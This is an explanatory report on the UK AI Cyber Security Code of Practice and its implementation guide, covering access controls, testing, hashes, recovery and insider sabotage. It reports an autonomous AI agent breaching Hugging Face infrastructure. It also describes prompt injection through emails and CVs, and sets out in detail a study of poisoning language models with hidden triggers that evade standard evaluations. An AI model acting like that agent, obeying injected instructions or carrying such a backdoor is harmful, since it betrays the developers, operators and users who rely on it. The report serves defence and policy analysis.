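Collections of incidents also differ in what they count. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is an entry in a monitor that classifies news reports, with an AI-generated explanation. The breach qualified as an "AI incident" because an AI agent had caused harm. If a person had broken into Hugging Face in the same way, the case might not have met the definition, even though the victim and the loss would have been the same. Elastic mentions the breach alongside a ransomware case and an espionage campaign in which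 the attackers also used AI. Those are cases of crime committed with AI, whether or not the victim develops AI.

Other collections mix attacks with research. The non-profit MITRE runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attack methods based on both real observations and realistic demonstrations. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026), a dataset released in June, contains 7,725 "real-world and research incidents", according to its announcement. These include deepfakes and other harms done with AI. The difference between this total and the 22 examples from 2024 doesn't show that attacks have surged, because the compilers of the two lists counted different things.

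Even within a single collection, it can be unclear what counts as one attack. The ID.me fraudster made at least 180 false claims but appears in the DSIT list as one case. Investigators recovered about 17,600 separate actions by the agents in the Hugging Face campaign, which most people would call one attack. Dubach cautions against using this unusual test to estimate how often agents will behave the same way.

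The missing attack rate matters less for deciding whether to act than for judging the results. In DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), ministers relied on the commissioned research to claim that there are "clear risks to AI security", and the case studies support that. They also expected baseline requirements to help reduce the number and impact of successful attacks. In its earlier call for views, DSIT said it intended to monitor the code's uptake and effectiveness. It can survey uptake, but without a count of attacks from before the code, it cannot show that their number has fallen.

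## What does the UK code ask developers to do against hacking?

The UK AI code has 72 provisions under 13 principles, which the UK government groups into five phases of an AI system's life. Developers have to consider 59 of the provisions, of which 39 are requirements ("shall") and 20 are recommendations ("should"). A few provisions contain both words and count here as requirements. Two of the 39 apply only when the Developer and the System Operator are separate organisations.

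| Phase | Principles | Requirements for Developers | Recommendations for Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 16 | 7 |
| Secure development | 5. Protect assets; 6. Secure infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 17 | 8 |
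| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with End-users and Affected Entities | 2 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour | 2 | 4 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 |

The design and development phases account for 33 of the 39 requirements, but the phases are only a rough guide to when each requirement applies. For example, incident plans and access controls come under development, though a company needs them for as long as the system runs.

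Many of the code's provisions help keep attackers out or limit the damage if they get in. Others, such as those on inventories, the origin of components and restoring a clean version, deal mainly with tampering and sabotage.

### The five groups

- **Developers**, who create or adapt AI, can be individuals as well as organisations, and their models can be proprietary or open-source.
- **System Operators**, who deploy it, include contractors working for other organisations.
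- **Data Custodians** control who may use the data and keep it accurate and intact, or set the policies for its use. One system can have several, because its data may come from several places.
- **End-users** are employees and UK consumers who use the system.
- **Affected Entities** are people and technologies "not directly affected" by an AI system or its decisions. They may never interact with it.

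The definition of Affected Entities is awkward. If a fraud model wrongly blocks a shopper's payment, the shopper is directly affected but does not use the model, and so seems to fit neither of the last two groups.

The UK government included End-users in the code mainly because it expects Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians to inform and protect them. End-users' only duty is to help protect sensitive data against unauthorised access.

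A company that only uses third-party AI components is likely to be just a System Operator. A reseller that neither develops nor deploys the models it sells is probably outside the code, although the Software code is likely to cover it. The code is also not meant for academics who build AI systems only for research and will not deploy them.

### Training staff

Developers must include AI security in their cyber security training, keep the material up to date and tailor it to each person's job. They must require all staff to keep up with new AI threats and train their programmers in secure coding for AI. The code recommends, but does not require, sending updates through several channels, such as newsletters and security bulletins.

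This training helps staff recognise attacks they might otherwise miss. An engineer who has never heard of indirect prompt injection has little reason to see an uploaded CV as a possible attack. Sotiropoulos suggests in the implementation guide that engineers building a chatbot learn to check inputs for such attacks, while those building a fraud detector learn about poisoning, evasion and model copying. Small organisations can train staff through code reviews and mentoring.

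The guide often refers readers to the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). Sotiropoulos co-leads that project, according to the UK government's web page introducing the code and guide, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version of the guide.

### Designing a system that attackers will test

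Before creating an AI system, a Developer must record the problem it is meant to solve, the security risks and how to reduce them. The Developer can use this step to choose a simpler design. For example, a company that only wants to sort customer comments into positive and negative may not need an LLM, which would add complexity and give attackers more ways to attack the system.

Developers must then analyse the threats to the system, usually through threat modelling. They map how data moves through the system, consider how someone could attack each part, estimate how likely and how severe each attack would be, and choose countermeasures. The analysis should cover attacks specific to AI as well as ordinary intrusions. Developers must repeat it when a new or changed setting creates a security risk.

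The results depend on what the system does. In one of the guide's examples, indirect prompt injection is a high risk for a chatbot used in recruitment and a low risk for the same chatbot summarising internal documents. A job applicant has a motive to hide instructions in a CV, but outsiders rarely write a company's internal documents.

Developers also have to manage the risks from functions they do not need. If a model can process images but the service only handles text, an attacker might still find a way to send it an image. Sotiropoulos recommends disabling or blocking the unused function.

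When a Developer cannot fix a threat, it must tell System Operators, who must tell End-users. For example, a company that supplies a fraud detector might warn a bank that criminals can still disguise some payments, so that the bank can watch for suspicious patterns. Warnings should describe the possible impact and recommend action, but the Developer has to judge how much detail it can give without helping attackers.

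Under provision 2.2, Developers must ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No developer can literally guarantee this, and the UK government accepts under provision 3.4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls are in place. A more realistic reading is that Developers must build in defences against known attacks and plan for some to succeed. The guide takes this approach, as its first measure for 2.2 is threat modelling, with a test for each control and a plan for recovery.

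A Developer that connects an AI system to other systems or data must give it only the permissions it needs, and must assess the risk of those permissions. This limits the damage from prompt injection, which a Developer may be unable to prevent. Suppose an assistant summarises incoming emails. If it can also send emails and open the customer database, an attacker could email it instructions to send them customer records. If it can only read the inbox, the same email might produce a misleading summary, but the assistant cannot send anything out.

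Sotiropoulos calls for "extreme care" with AI agents, because their actions are not fully predictable and an attacker may be able to steer them. He suggests listing every connection and permission and asking a security specialist what harm the system could do with them. He also advises considering what would happen if the system used its connections in the wrong order or for an unintended purpose.

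**Human oversight.** The code recommends that Developers make it possible for people to oversee the system and easy for them to assess its outputs. Effective oversight means that an attacker who has manipulated the model also has to get past a person. If a Developer relies on human oversight to control a risk, the code requires it to build, check and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work.

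The right kind of oversight depends on how much harm a wrong action could do. If a chatbot books an unwanted appointment, somebody can cancel it later, so an override is enough. A mistake in a personalised offer to a customer could bring legal trouble, so in the guide's example an employee approves each offer first. Sotiropoulos warns against interfaces that condition people to click "approve", and suggests checking regularly whether reviewers make the right decisions.

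### Restricting access to data, weights and servers

Developers must protect sensitive data, including training and test data, from unauthorised access. Where training data or model weights could be confidential, they must also "put proportionate protections in place". These provisions address theft by outsiders and staff.

Most of the suggested measures are familiar, such as encrypting stored files and network traffic, giving each employee only the access their job requires, and asking for a second proof of identity at login. They also include alerts for unusual access to the model weights or for large downloads, which may be the first sign that somebody is copying a model. For LLM providers, Sotiropoulos adds isolated storage for the weights, following advice from CISA and its partner agencies.

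Provision 6.1, which covers access more broadly, requires developers to evaluate their access controls and identify appropriate measures to secure APIs, models, data and the pipelines that process them. The text doesn't say that developers have to implement these measures, but that must be the intention, and the guide is written on that assumption.

Developers must create **dedicated environments** for development and model tuning, and use technical controls to separate them from other systems. Non-public training data must stay in the training and development environments. An intruder who breaks into the public-facing server should then find no customer records there and no easy route to the machines that hold them. The guide also suggests using artificial or anonymised records in development where possible, so that a break-in there exposes less.

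**API limits.** A Developer that offers an API to outsiders must apply controls against attacks through it. The UK government gives the example of limiting how quickly users can query the model. This slows down anyone trying to copy the model from its answers, as the Berkeley researchers did with commercial translation services, or to flood it with poisoned feedback.

Suppose a competitor needs one million answers to build a useful copy, and each account is limited to 60 requests a minute. One account would take about 11.6 days, and ten accounts would take a little over a day. The numbers are invented, but they show that a limit on each account provides little protection against somebody who can open many accounts. The guide therefore adds a gateway that checks and logs each request, and software that looks for repetitive or unusual queries. It leaves the limit as "X requests per minute",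 because a reasonable number depends on what honest customers need.

Developers must publish a clear policy on how to report security weaknesses. Researchers were behind most of the examples in the DSIT assessment, so a Developer may well hear about a weakness from a researcher before a criminal uses it. For a small organisation, the guide suggests a contact email address and a commitment to respond within 48 hours.

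**Incident plans.** Developers must create, test and maintain a plan for managing AI security incidents and a recovery plan. The clients the DSIT assessors interviewed had no such plans, so this requirement could change practice more than most. A chatbot company's plan might explain how to isolate malicious queries, tighten input checks and switch to a backup model. Testing the plan may reveal problems, such as nobody on duty having the authority to shut down the API.

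Companies that rent cloud services should also make sure their contracts support these measures. This is a recommendation rather than a requirement, perhaps because a small customer has little power to change a large provider's terms. In the guide's example, a chatbot company switches providers after its old one refuses to include the company's security terms.

### Testing and informing users

Developers must test the security of every model, application and system they release to System Operators or End-users. The guide recommends basing the tests on the threat model. For example, if the team has identified PDF uploads as a route for indirect prompt injection, the testers should try to attack the system with a PDF.

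Most of the more specific advice on testing is only recommended:

- Developers should use independent testers with skills relevant to the system.
- They should share their findings with System Operators.
- They should check whether users could work out non-public parts of the model, or its training data, from the outputs.
- They should check whether outputs give users unintended influence over the system.

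A Developer could therefore meet the testing requirement using its own staff, without checking whether customers can extract training data. That is a significant gap for a company that trains on confidential records. One remedy in the guide is to give customers less precise answers. If a fraud detector returns "high risk" instead of an exact score, an attacker learns less from each attempt.

System Operators must give users accessible guidance on how to use and configure the system, including its limitations and likely failures. They must explain how the system uses, accesses and stores users' data, and tell users about security updates. If the Developer is a separate organisation, it must supply the information the operator needs. Good instructions prevent some break-ins that changing the model would not, such as those that start when a customer leaves an API key in a public file. Developers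 should also help users contain the damage after an incident, under a process agreed in the contract.

### Updates, logs and disposal

Developers must provide security updates "where possible" and notify System Operators, who must pass the updates on to End-users. They must have a contingency plan for systems they cannot update. The guide gives the example of an old fraud detector that depends on outdated software. Its owner puts it on a separate part of the network and monitors it more closely, so that an intruder who exploits a known weakness in the software cannot easily reach the rest of the network.

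Retraining can change how a model behaves, so a major update may introduce new weaknesses. Developers should treat such an update as a new version and test its security again. They should also help operators assess the changes, for instance by offering a preview.

System Operators must log system and user actions. A Developer must do so only if it also runs the system. The code only advises operators to analyse these logs, which is weak because unread logs cannot stop an attack in progress. Hugging Face caught the July 2026 breach through active monitoring. The code also recommends that developers and operators monitor performance for changes that could affect security.

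Attackers can also target logs, particularly when they contain private conversations. Sotiropoulos advises the chatbot company to record details such as times and session numbers, and to avoid storing full prompts unless they are anonymised or needed to solve a problem.

Developers must involve Data Custodians when they retire a system and delete its data. When they transfer or share ownership of a model or its training data, they must involve Data Custodians and securely dispose of the assets. Disposal makes sense for copies left over after a sale, but it is less clear what a company should dispose of when it shares ownership and will continue to use the model.

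### A small firm that sells a fine-tuned model

A hypothetical firm with eight employees takes an openly available language model, trains it further on confidential contracts from its clients, and runs the result on rented cloud servers. Law firms pay to query the model through an API.

The firm is a Developer because it adapts the model, a System Operator because it runs it, and a Data Custodian because it controls access to the contracts. All 72 provisions (49 requirements and 23 recommendations) could therefore apply. Some apply only in circumstances that may not arise. For instance, the firm needs to justify using a poorly documented model only if it has chosen one.

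The main measures against hacking would be:

| Area | What the firm must do | What it should do | What the guide suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Train everyone on AI threats relevant to their job | Share updates through several channels | Use code reviews, mentoring and team sessions |
| Design | Analyse threats and limit the model's permissions | Make human oversight possible | Use reusable templates and free diagram tools |
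| Contracts and weights | Restrict access and protect confidential weights proportionately | Check that the cloud contract supports these measures | Encrypt files, require a second proof of identity and set alerts for large downloads |
| API | Apply controls against attacks through it | Check whether answers reveal training data | Limit requests, log them and look for repetitive queries |
| Incidents | Publish a reporting policy and test an incident plan | Agree in contracts how to support customers | Publish a contact address and respond within 48 hours |
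| Testing | Test security before each release | Use independent testers | Combine a small internal team with outside volunteers |
| Maintenance | Provide updates where possible and keep logs | Analyse the logs and retest after major updates | Fix the most serious weaknesses first |

The firm must also assess the base model before using it, and when it retires the service it must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

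None of the guide's four scenarios matches this firm exactly. Like this firm, the fraud-detection company fine-tunes and hosts an open model, the LLM provider sells access through an API, and the organisation in the "open-access LLM" scenario is small. The firm has to combine the advice and could easily make a mistake. In the open-access scenario, API request limits are "not applicable" because the organisation releases its model for others to run. This firm sells access through an API, so it is required to have controls on the API.

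Sotiropoulos reduces the paperwork for small teams but keeps the requirements in place. A small team can document its risk assessments on a wiki page instead of adopting a formal risk management framework, and it does not need a governance board to approve its threat models. His suggestion of volunteer testers suits an openly released model better than this service, because the firm would have to let strangers probe a model trained on its clients' contracts. The firm might do better to pay an independent tester for a few days.

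If the budget is tight, the firm could reasonably start by controlling access to the contracts, the API and the cloud accounts. An intruder with a stolen password could take everything at once, while someone extracting text through the API would probably get only fragments. This is a judgement about one invented firm, and the code does not rank its provisions.

The law firms may have duties too. A firm that builds its own chatbot on the API is creating an AI system, which makes it a Developer and probably a System Operator. A lawyer who types questions into a finished application is an End-user.

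### How much the wording leaves open

The requirement to protect weights leaves much to the Developer's judgment. The Developer decides whether the weights "could be confidential" and what protection is "proportionate", but the code does not specify what the protection should be proportionate to. The small firm might base its protection on the cost of retraining its model, while its clients would care more about whether a thief could recover their contracts from the weights. Security spending could differ greatly depending on which concern the firm uses.

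The guide does not settle the question. Its entry for this provision refers readers to the general measures for sensitive data, and the code does not define higher levels of protection for more valuable or dangerous models. A company whose weights are already public does not need to keep them secret, although its training data may still be confidential.

Other provisions are similarly flexible. Access measures must be "appropriate", and Developers must provide updates "where possible". Sotiropoulos explains that "regularly" can range from continuously for high risks to once a year for low ones. He also says that companies can meet the provisions through methods the guide does not mention. He is stricter about the recommendations, which he expects organisations to follow unless they do not apply to the type of model.

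The UK government probably left the methods open because the code covers such a wide range of technologies and organisations, though it does not give a reason in the code. Its *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* described the draft as baseline requirements "for all AI technologies". The guide is intended for readers ranging from large enterprises and government departments to charities and independent developers. Isolated storage for weights, for example, may be sensible for a company with a valuable LLM but pointless for a charity that rents a chatbot.

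Respondents to the call for views wanted more detail on how to implement the code, so the UK government commissioned the separate guide. Keeping the guide separate lets officials add new attacks and countermeasures without rewriting the requirements. In May 2025 ETSI published its own guide, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems*, and the UK government had said it would update its version to match.

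Customers are at a disadvantage because two suppliers can both claim to follow the code when one keeps its weights in isolated storage and the other relies on ordinary cloud settings. Developers and System Operators that work with an external provider must carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider follows the code. They will learn more by asking how the provider protects its weights, who can access them and when the incident plan was last tested than by asking only whether it complies.

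## How are developers asked to guard against tampering and sabotage?

Access controls and API limits won't keep every intruder out, and an attacker can poison a public web page without breaking into the developer's systems. The UK AI code therefore also has provisions for preventing and detecting unauthorised changes, tracing what they affected and undoing them. Each step depends on the earlier ones. For example, a developer needs to know which version of a model was clean before restoring it.

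### Inventories, versions and input checks

Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians must keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how the assets depend on one another (provision 5.1). They must also have processes and tools to track, authenticate and secure those assets and manage their versions (5.2). In Sotiropoulos's implementation guide, a fraud-detection company's inventory lists each model's version, source, training datasets and retraining history. If a supplier reports that one of its datasets contains planted records, the company can look up which models were trained on it.

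Version control software saves each version of a file and records who changed it and when, so a team can compare versions or go back to an earlier one. Programmers have long used it for code, and the guide extends it to training data and models. The fraud-detection company allows updates only through an automated release process, with approvals for critical assets. An alert goes off if somebody changes a model or dataset in any other way. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, CISA and its partner agencies also recommend version control for code, models, parameters, data and tests.

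These measures should catch an intruder who edits a file directly. They are much less effective against a harmful change made through the approved process, because it leaves the same record as a harmless one.

Developers, operators and custodians must check and clean the data and inputs they can access (5.4.1). They must repeat the checks whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. The guide's suggestions include removing malicious entries from transaction records and scanning large collections of text for duplicates. Automated checks of this kind find crude problems, but they can't detect a fraudulent payment labelled "honest" if only someone who knows what happened to the money can tell it from an honest one.

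### Components from outside

Most developers use some outside components, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers could exploit a flaw in one to expose training data, degrade the system or run malicious code. Under the UK AI code, Developers and System Operators must assess the AI security risks of any external component and carry out due diligence (2.4). They must also follow secure supply chain processes (7.1), which in the guide means taking components only from approved sources and recording each one's source, version, licence and history.

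System Operators that choose a poorly documented or poorly secured model must be able to justify the decision in writing (7.2). They and the Developers must then assess the risks and put mitigating controls in place (7.2.1).

In one of the guide's examples, the fraud-detection company finds a model on a public hub that beats all its rivals on false alarms but has no documentation. The model's creator can't provide any more details. The company adopts it anyway, because fewer false alarms would help it stand out in the market, and records how the model compared with the alternatives. It also takes several precautions:

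- It scans the file for hidden commands and tests the model against adversarial inputs.
- It uses the model only on low-risk cases at first and monitors it closely.
- It signs a contract with former members of the model's development team to help with testing.

The UK government's guide lets a company use a model of unknown origin if it records a good reason, such as the lack of another supplier or a commercial advantage. The requirement will therefore rarely stop a company from using such a model. Scanning a model for hidden commands also offers limited protection, because the scan looks for program code and can't find a backdoor in the weights.

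Developers and System Operators must re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use (7.3). This could reveal that a downloaded model performs worse than its supplier claimed, or differently from the last version. For a chatbot that relies on another company's model, however, the guide lets the developer consult the provider's evaluations instead of running its own. That saves money, but it seems to conflict with the requirement to "re-run" evaluations, and the provider's results can't reveal changes made after the tests.

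### How hashes and signatures work

A cryptographic hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, the method the guide gives as an example, produces a 64-character value whether the file contains one word or a large model's weights. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so an attacker can't adjust a tampered model until its hash matches the original's.

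Under provision 8.1.2, Developers must release hashes for the model components they make available to others, so that recipients can "verify the authenticity of the components". Recipients calculate the hash of the file they received and compare it with the published value.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the same as the one used to calculate the published hash. The recipient still has to trust the source of that hash, because an intruder who controls the download page can replace both the model and the hash. Sotiropoulos advises organisations that release open models to publish the hashes on model hubs, on their own website and in their code repository, so that an intruder would have to alter all three. CISA and its partners recommend keeping hash values in a secure vault.

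A digital signature also gives evidence of who released the file. The developer creates two mathematically linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it publishes. To sign a model, the developer's software calculates the hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since signing and that the signer had the private key. It identifies the developer only if the recipient has the right public key and nobody has stolen the private one.

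Suppose that on 1 June the fraud-detection company publishes a model and its hash, which begins 7c1e. On 10 June an intruder replaces the file on the download server. A bank downloads the file on 12 June and calculates a hash that begins 52b0. The hashes differ, so the bank doesn't install the model.

Now suppose the tampering happened in May, when an attacker slipped mislabelled payments into the training data. The company trains on them without noticing, and the finished model contains a backdoor. The company publishes the model's hash, which begins 9d44. The bank calculates the same hash and installs the model, which will let the attacker's payments through. The check worked as intended, because the bank received the exact file the company released.

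The hash values in this example are invented. The table shows the check results for these two attacks and three variations, assuming the company also signs its models and publishes the hash in a second place the attacker can't reach.

| What happened | Hash on the download page | Hash published elsewhere | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder swaps the model file | Differs | Differs | Invalid |
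| An intruder swaps the file and the hash beside it | Matches | Differs | Invalid |
| An intruder does the same and signs the new file with a stolen key | Matches | Differs | Valid |
| An attacker poisons the training data | Matches | Matches | Valid |
| An employee alters the model before the company hashes and signs it | Matches | Matches | Valid |

The UK AI code requires Developers to publish hashes but does not mention signatures, and no provision plainly requires recipients to check the hashes. The duties to authenticate assets and follow secure supply chain processes suggest that recipients should do so, and the guide recommends using checksums (hashes or similar values) to verify components. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard that grew out of the code, has the same gap. By contrast, HITRUST, a US organisation that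 runs a security certification scheme, requires organisations to check the hashes or signatures of downloaded models, software packages, datasets and language model tools before using them.

Customers who use a model through an API never receive the file, so they can't check its hash and have to trust the provider to run the right version. The guide says an LLM provider should keep hashes of each version internally and supply them to partners that host the model, such as a cloud company that resells it.

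### How many documents an attacker needs

No check on the finished file detects poisoning, so it matters how hard poisoning is. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the attacks it tested needed a roughly constant number of poisoned samples in a language model's initial training data, even as models grew. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so a fixed share would become impractical to poison.

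The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (roughly, learned numbers). The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and amount of data. They tried each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and ran each test three times with different random starts.

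Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To test this, they ran 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the outputs, which measures how unpredictable text is. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

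The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 it worked on models of every size tested and raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard amount of training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

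The researchers found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. In the Llama experiment, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the researchers increased the latter from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got similar results when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public API.

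The study is strong evidence that a small, fixed number of documents can teach a model a simple hidden behaviour. It is weaker evidence that an outsider could do this to a commercial product:

- The researchers put the documents straight into the training set, so they did not have to get them past a developer's collection and filtering.
- Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues in much larger ones.
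- Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours. More complicated ones may need more documents.
- They did not test whether a backdoor from initial training would survive realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

Even with these limits, the result means that a developer should judge suspicious documents by their number rather than their share of the training data. A set of 250 strange documents could matter even in a huge collection. Random spot checks won't help much in finding them. If all the documents in the largest model's training set had been as long as the poisoned ones, about one in 620,000 would have been poisoned, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have had less than a 2% chance of seeing one.

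### Noticing that a model has changed

The UK AI code's recommendations to analyse logs (12.2) and track performance (12.4) are also meant to catch the effects of poisoning and of drift, a gradual change in a model's accuracy as real-world conditions diverge from its training data. The code says Operators and Developers should also monitor the system's internal states where that could help with security (12.3).

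In one of the guide's examples, a 20% jump in fraud signals triggers an investigation. The team isolates the recent training data, finds skewed entries and returns to an earlier version of the model. Sotiropoulos also suggests watching how much weight the model gives to each feature of a payment. If location suddenly matters much less, criminals may have started hiding theirs or somebody may have tampered with the model, and the team can't determine which from the alert alone.

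Slow changes are easier to miss. Suppose the company compares each week's accuracy with the previous week's and investigates any fall of two percentage points. An attacker whose poisoned feedback lowers accuracy by half a point a week will never trigger an investigation, but after ten weeks the total fall will be five points. Comparing every version with the same trusted version avoids this problem.

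A backdoor is harder to notice than either kind of change because the model behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger. If a criminal uses it on 20 payments out of a million, the errors are 0.002% of the total, too few to show up in accuracy figures. Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can miss backdoors for this reason. Their poisoned Llama models scored about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned on clean data, so re-running such tests under provision 7.3 would probably not have revealed the backdoors.

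Testers who search for the trigger itself have no realistic chance of guessing it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take more than 30 years. A close guess doesn't help much either, because the poisoned models usually ignored phrases that only resembled the trigger. Researchers are working on better ways to draw out hidden behaviour, and in 2024 Rando and colleagues reported on a competition to find planted backdoors in language models.

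Filtering the data before training is the other main defence, but it has limits. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Bouaziz and colleagues made a model learn responses to particular prompts without putting either in the training data, so a filter that searched for them would have found nothing. Souly's team does see one advantage for defenders, who can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned examples. They still call for defences that work at scale against a small, constant number of poisoned examples, which suggests that developers shouldn't count on finding a backdoor with the methods available in late 2025.

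### Is a web address and a date enough?

Developers who use public training data must record where it came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it (8.2). The record should include at least the source, such as the web page's address, and the date and time of collection (8.2.1). The UK government expects the address and date to show whether a reported attack affected the developer's data.

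Developers can sometimes use a log of when they collected each web page to work out whether they have poisoned text. Suppose a website owner reports that an intruder changed a page between 3 and 9 March. A developer that logged collecting the page on 5 March very likely has the poisoned text, while one that collected it on 1 March does not.

The record is less useful if nobody knows when a page changed. *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) described this problem. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages itself. Whoever controls a page can change its content after the dataset's compilers have looked at it, while the address stays the same. According to Souly and colleagues, the 2023 paper also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text from Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of the training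 dataset Dolma. That share is about 1,700 times the share that 250 documents made up of the training data for the largest model in the 2025 study.

For a dataset of this kind, the log has to give the date when the developer itself downloaded the data. A date copied from the dataset's documentation would show when somebody else saw a harmless page.

A better record would also include a hash of each page as the developer received it. If an investigator later recovers the poisoned version, the developer can compare hashes to determine whether it received that version. Compilers could also publish a hash with each address, so that anyone who downloads the page later can tell whether it has changed. Many innocent changes, such as a new advertisement or a corrected spelling, would also alter the hash, so developers would have to discard some good pages or review them.

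The second is a copy of the text itself. A hash can confirm a match with a known poisoned page, but nobody can recover the original text from it. If the only clue is that a trigger phrase is in circulation, the developer has to search the documents. Keeping them takes storage and can raise copyright and privacy problems, which may be why the code's minimum is so short. A developer that keeps only addresses and dates may be able to tell that it visited a suspicious website, but not what text it collected there.

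The detailed minimum applies only to public data. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied this route less. The code does recommend recording the sources of fine-tuning data and human feedback (8.1.1), and the guide suggests keeping contact details for suppliers of commercial datasets.

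### Logs of changes to models and prompts

Developers must keep an audit trail of the system, including how they operate and manage models, datasets and prompts over their lifetime (2.3). They must also keep an audit trail of the system's design and maintenance plans (8.1). They should log changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how the system works (8.3).

The prompt log should be required, not just recommended. If somebody deletes a shop chatbot's instruction never to approve refunds above £100, the model's hash will still match because the weights have not changed. The program code may not have changed either. Without a record of the prompt, the shop might blame the model's unpredictability for a series of large refunds.

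The provisions are also slightly inconsistent, because 2.3 requires an audit trail that covers prompts, while 8.3 makes a log of changes to them optional. A cautious developer would treat the log as required. The guide suggests recording the date, the user's identity and a description of each change, and alerting administrators when somebody edits a prompt that contains safety rules. The log should be stored where people who can edit the prompts can't alter it.

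### Going back to a clean version

Provision 6.5 requires developers to have a recovery plan for the AI system. System Operators must adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI (5.3) and should make sure they can restore a "known good state" (5.3.1), but neither provision names developers.

The guide recommends that the fraud-detection company back up its latest clean dataset and model, and have manual procedures to keep the service going during the repair. A chatbot company needs copies of its prompts, reference documents and settings. CISA and its partners add that developers should keep encrypted copies of each release in a tamper-proof location and store the keys elsewhere, so that an intruder who reaches one location doesn't automatically get both.

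The hard part is knowing which version is good. Suppose the company retrains its model on the first day of every month and keeps the last six versions. Poisoned data enters the March retraining, and the company finds out on 10 September. It still has the versions from April to September, all trained on the poisoned data. If it had kept a year's worth, it could have gone back to February's model, though that model would not have been trained on seven months of new fraud patterns. The company would also need its records of the training data to identify February's version as the last clean one.

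Sotiropoulos acknowledges that developers may not always be able to restore a model to a good state and may have to train a new one. Backups still help, because the team can remove the bad records and start again from an earlier point. Retraining is affordable for a small fraud model, but for a large language model whose initial training data was poisoned, it could mean repeating the most expensive part of the work.

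Further training on clean data might be a cheaper repair. When Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed varied with how they had planted it, and they had too few cases to explain why. A developer who tried this couldn't assume the backdoor was gone just because the model passed its tests.

Responsibility for recovery is split awkwardly when one company develops a model and another runs it. A bank that hosts a fraud-detection model can reinstall last year's copy, but only the developer has the training data and intermediate versions needed to build a clean replacement. The bank would benefit from a contract that specifies how long the developer must keep these materials and how quickly it must deliver a new model.

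### Sabotage by insiders

The UK AI code does not mention insiders, whose legitimate access lets them tamper with a model without hacking anything. It does not require developers to vet staff or have a second person approve sensitive changes.

The general provisions on access and audit trails still help. Organisations should also encourage employees to report security risks (2.5.1), and a colleague may notice something odd before any software detects it.

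Suppose an engineer whose job is to prepare training data adds 250 doctored examples to a fine-tuning set of 100,000. The access controls let the engineer in, because the work requires it. Version control records the addition as a routine update. The model passes its tests, and the company publishes a valid hash. If somebody discovers the resulting backdoor a year later, the log will show whose account added the examples. The log may deter the engineer and will help investigators, as long as the engineer couldn't alter it or use a colleague's account, but it doesn't prevent the sabotage.

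The guide goes somewhat further than the code. It lists "insider abuse" among the risks of keeping poor records on training data, and it recommends approvals for changes to critical models and datasets. It does not say that the approver must be someone other than the person making the change.

A developer that takes sabotage seriously could add several measures of its own:

- A second person reviews every change to training data, weights and system prompts.
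- The company hashes the dataset after the review, and the training software refuses any dataset with a different hash. This stops anyone from swapping the data between approval and training.
- The person who signs a release is not the person who trained the model.
- Logs go to a separate system that engineers can't edit.

Review is more promising for fine-tuning data than for the vast collections used in initial training. A colleague who reads a random 500 of the 100,000 examples has about a 71% chance of seeing at least one of the doctored ones, but may not recognise it. An answer that explains how to commit a crime would stand out, but a payment with the wrong label would not. An insider may also know how the company checks its data and can choose examples that will pass, which reduces the defender's advantage that Souly and colleagues describe.

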